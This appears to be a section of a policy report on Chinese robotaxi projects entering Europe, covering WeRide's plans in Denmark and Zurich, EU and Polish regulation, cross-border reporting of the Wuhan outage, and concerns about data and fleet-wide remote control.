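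WeRide announced its Danish project with GreenMobility, an electric car-sharing company, on 3 August 2026. B.T.'s *GreenMobility vil sende selvkørende biler på gaden i 2027* (2026) reported that they want driverless cars on Danish streets in the first half of 2027. Denmark is WeRide's sixth European country, according to AsiaOne's *China's WeRide enters Denmark, extending European footprint* (2026).

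The project is at an earlier stage than Apollo Go's two projects. China Daily's *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026) reported that the launch needs regulatory approval and that the partners will work with Danish road and transport authorities, but it did not name the authority that decides. The companies plan to use WeRide's GXR, which they describe as compliant with EU rules. It is unclear whether safety drivers will ride in the cars at first, though that would be normal. GreenMobility already looks after a fleet of shared cars, so it should know how to recover a vehicle from the street, but that is different from getting a frightened passenger out of one in moving traffic.

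WeRide's other European work is also mostly tests and pilots, as China Economic Review's *China’s WeRide enters Denmark, extends self-driving tech footprint* (2026) notes. The most advanced is in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, where the public could book rides by 2 October, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026) reported that Uber and WeRide had announced their own plan to bring on-demand robotaxis to the Zurich region in June.

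The Furttal trial is very small, with ASTRA approving two converted Nissan Ariyas, and two more to follow, on 221 kilometres of road with about 460 stops. The trial's phases resemble AmiGo's, but in the last one a single operator may oversee up to four cars, one more than China allows. A fault that stopped all four cars would be manageable, but the ratio would matter much more if WeRide and Uber kept it for a fleet of hundreds.

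### What EU rules add

The EU regulates the vehicle, and each member state decides whether and how driverless services may use its roads. Under EU type-approval rules adopted in 2022, a fully automated car that cannot continue driving must aim to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and road. Passengers must be able to request a stop. A remote operator may help, but the automated system must keep driving.

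A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to justify cars that stop in a fast lane when they lose their connection. But the EU rules leave the number of remote staff and the rescue of passengers largely to the national authorities that license the service, so a car could have a valid EU approval even if its operator had nobody to send to it.

This division also slows companies down, because they need separate permission in each country. In June 2026, 18 member states signed a declaration on large cross-border test areas, common approval principles and coordinated permits, China Daily reported. A rule on mass stoppages would fit well in the common principles. Without one, a company could prove in one country that its cars handle a lost connection but not have to prove it in the next.

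### Poland

Poland has no known approved commercial robotaxi service. None of the European projects described above is in Poland, although WeRide has entered neighbouring Slovakia.

Poland has had rules for testing automated cars on public roads since 2018. They require a permit from the authority that manages traffic on the road, and a person in the driver's seat who can take over at any time. The second requirement rules out a driverless taxi service. It also meant the rules had little need to cover remote staff or stranded passengers, because the person in the driver's seat can drive the car away if it loses its connection.

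Newer test rules were under discussion by October 2026. That month, in eGospodarka.pl's *Auta autonomiczne w Polsce*, the company Kasat asked whether the rules would open Polish roads to automated cars and who would be responsible for an algorithm's mistake. Permission to test would still not allow a company to sell rides. A law for commercial services would have to identify the company responsible for a driverless car, which is especially important where a Chinese supplier, a ride-hailing app and a local fleet owner share the work.

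Kasat also reported that 65% of Poles were afraid to let a machine control a car. The figure does not show whether they fear crashes, being stranded or something else.

The Polish debate has covered safety, law and jobs. In Polskie Radio's *Pojazdy autonomiczne. "Algorytm będzie wymuszał jazdę zgodną z prawem"*, Jakub Faryś, who heads the Polish Automotive Industry Association, discussed when driverless taxis might arrive and how the law should treat them. Algorithms will probably make cars obey traffic law in ordinary driving, as the programme's title suggests, but the Wuhan cars blocked roads without anybody deciding to break a rule. Rzeczpospolita's *Robotaksówki ruszają na podbój Europy. Taksówkarze szykują się na starcie z maszynami* (2026) reported from Zagreb and London on taxi drivers who feared for their jobs and on talk of "minor sabotage" against the cars.

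It is unclear whether Polish officials have drawn any conclusions from the Wuhan outage. Because Poland is starting late, they could still require a lost-connection test and a rescue plan agreed with the local fire service and police before the first driverless service opens.

### Reporting an outage in another country

The Wuhan outage was in the news the next day, but European regulators needed Baidu to tell them the cause. ASTRA approved a trial with Baidu's cars while the public explanation was still "system failure". ASTRA may have received a fuller explanation in private, but neither its description of the trial nor PostBus's announcements mention one.

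No obvious rule would have forced Baidu to provide one. ASTRA's description of the AmiGo trial mentions no duty to report failures abroad. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information, but it does not appear to contain a specific duty to report a foreign outage. EU type approval requires manufacturers to report safety problems with approved vehicles in service. That duty probably would not cover a car in Wuhan that never had EU approval, even if it shared software with one in Europe.

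A permit condition could close this gap without new legislation. The company would have to report any event worldwide in which one fault stopped, say, ten or more cars that used the same software or type of server. It would also have to explain the cause and show whether its local cars had the same weakness. Regulators could agree to keep server details confidential, but if a company still refused to explain a failure, they would have good reason to keep safety drivers in its cars.

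### Whether Wuhan changed the timetables

The clearest change in any of the three projects is that PostBus has become slightly less specific about when AmiGo will start. In October 2025, it planned to offer AmiGo to customers from the first quarter of 2027, according to SGBA's *PostAuto brings automated vehicles to eastern Switzerland with AmiGo* (2025). By June 2026 it expected regular service "from 2027", and PostBus' *AmiGo receives FEDRO special permit* gives the start as "from around 2027". Baidu still aimed for regular driverless operations by early 2027, Reuters reported on 12 June.

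PostBus's looser wording may reflect a delay, ordinary caution or nothing, and the company has not linked it to Wuhan. The original plan already depended on a long series of tests. None of the three projects has announced a change that would more strongly suggest Wuhan's influence, such as an extra test of lost connections, a smaller fleet or a longer period with safety drivers.

The regulators' lack of reaction is partly understandable, because the tests then under way had safety drivers who could move a car that lost its connection. Regulators will face a harder decision when PostBus, Lyft or GreenMobility asks to remove the driver. They can still set conditions then, and they should have months of local test results to compare with what Baidu or WeRide tells them.

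### Chinese data and ownership

Some Europeans also worry that Chinese robotaxis constantly film the streets and record where passengers go. 葉 (2026), in *蘇黎世機場歐洲首創 L4 無人公車上路 全面自動化營運*, writes that data from WeRide's vehicles falls under Chinese intelligence law because the company is based in Guangzhou. The article, about WeRide buses at Zurich airport, does not explain how Chinese authorities would get the data. In practice, the risk depends on where the company stores the data, who can open it and whether engineers in China connect to the cars for maintenance.

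The United States treated the issue as a national security matter. The Commerce Department proposed restrictions on Chinese automated-driving systems in September 2024 and adopted final rules in January 2025. Britain and Switzerland have not barred Baidu's test cars from their roads.

Keeping data in Europe would not make the cars more reliable. A server in Zurich can fail like one in Wuhan, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco even though the company is American. Even a reliable car could send video to people who should not have it. Regulators therefore need to check who can access the data and, separately, test what the cars do when they lose their connection.

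Both concerns involve the ability to control a whole fleet remotely. If somebody at the supplier can stop every car with one command, then a mistake, a hacker or a government order could also stop them all. A local operator could reduce all three risks by requiring its own approval for any command that affects more than a few cars.
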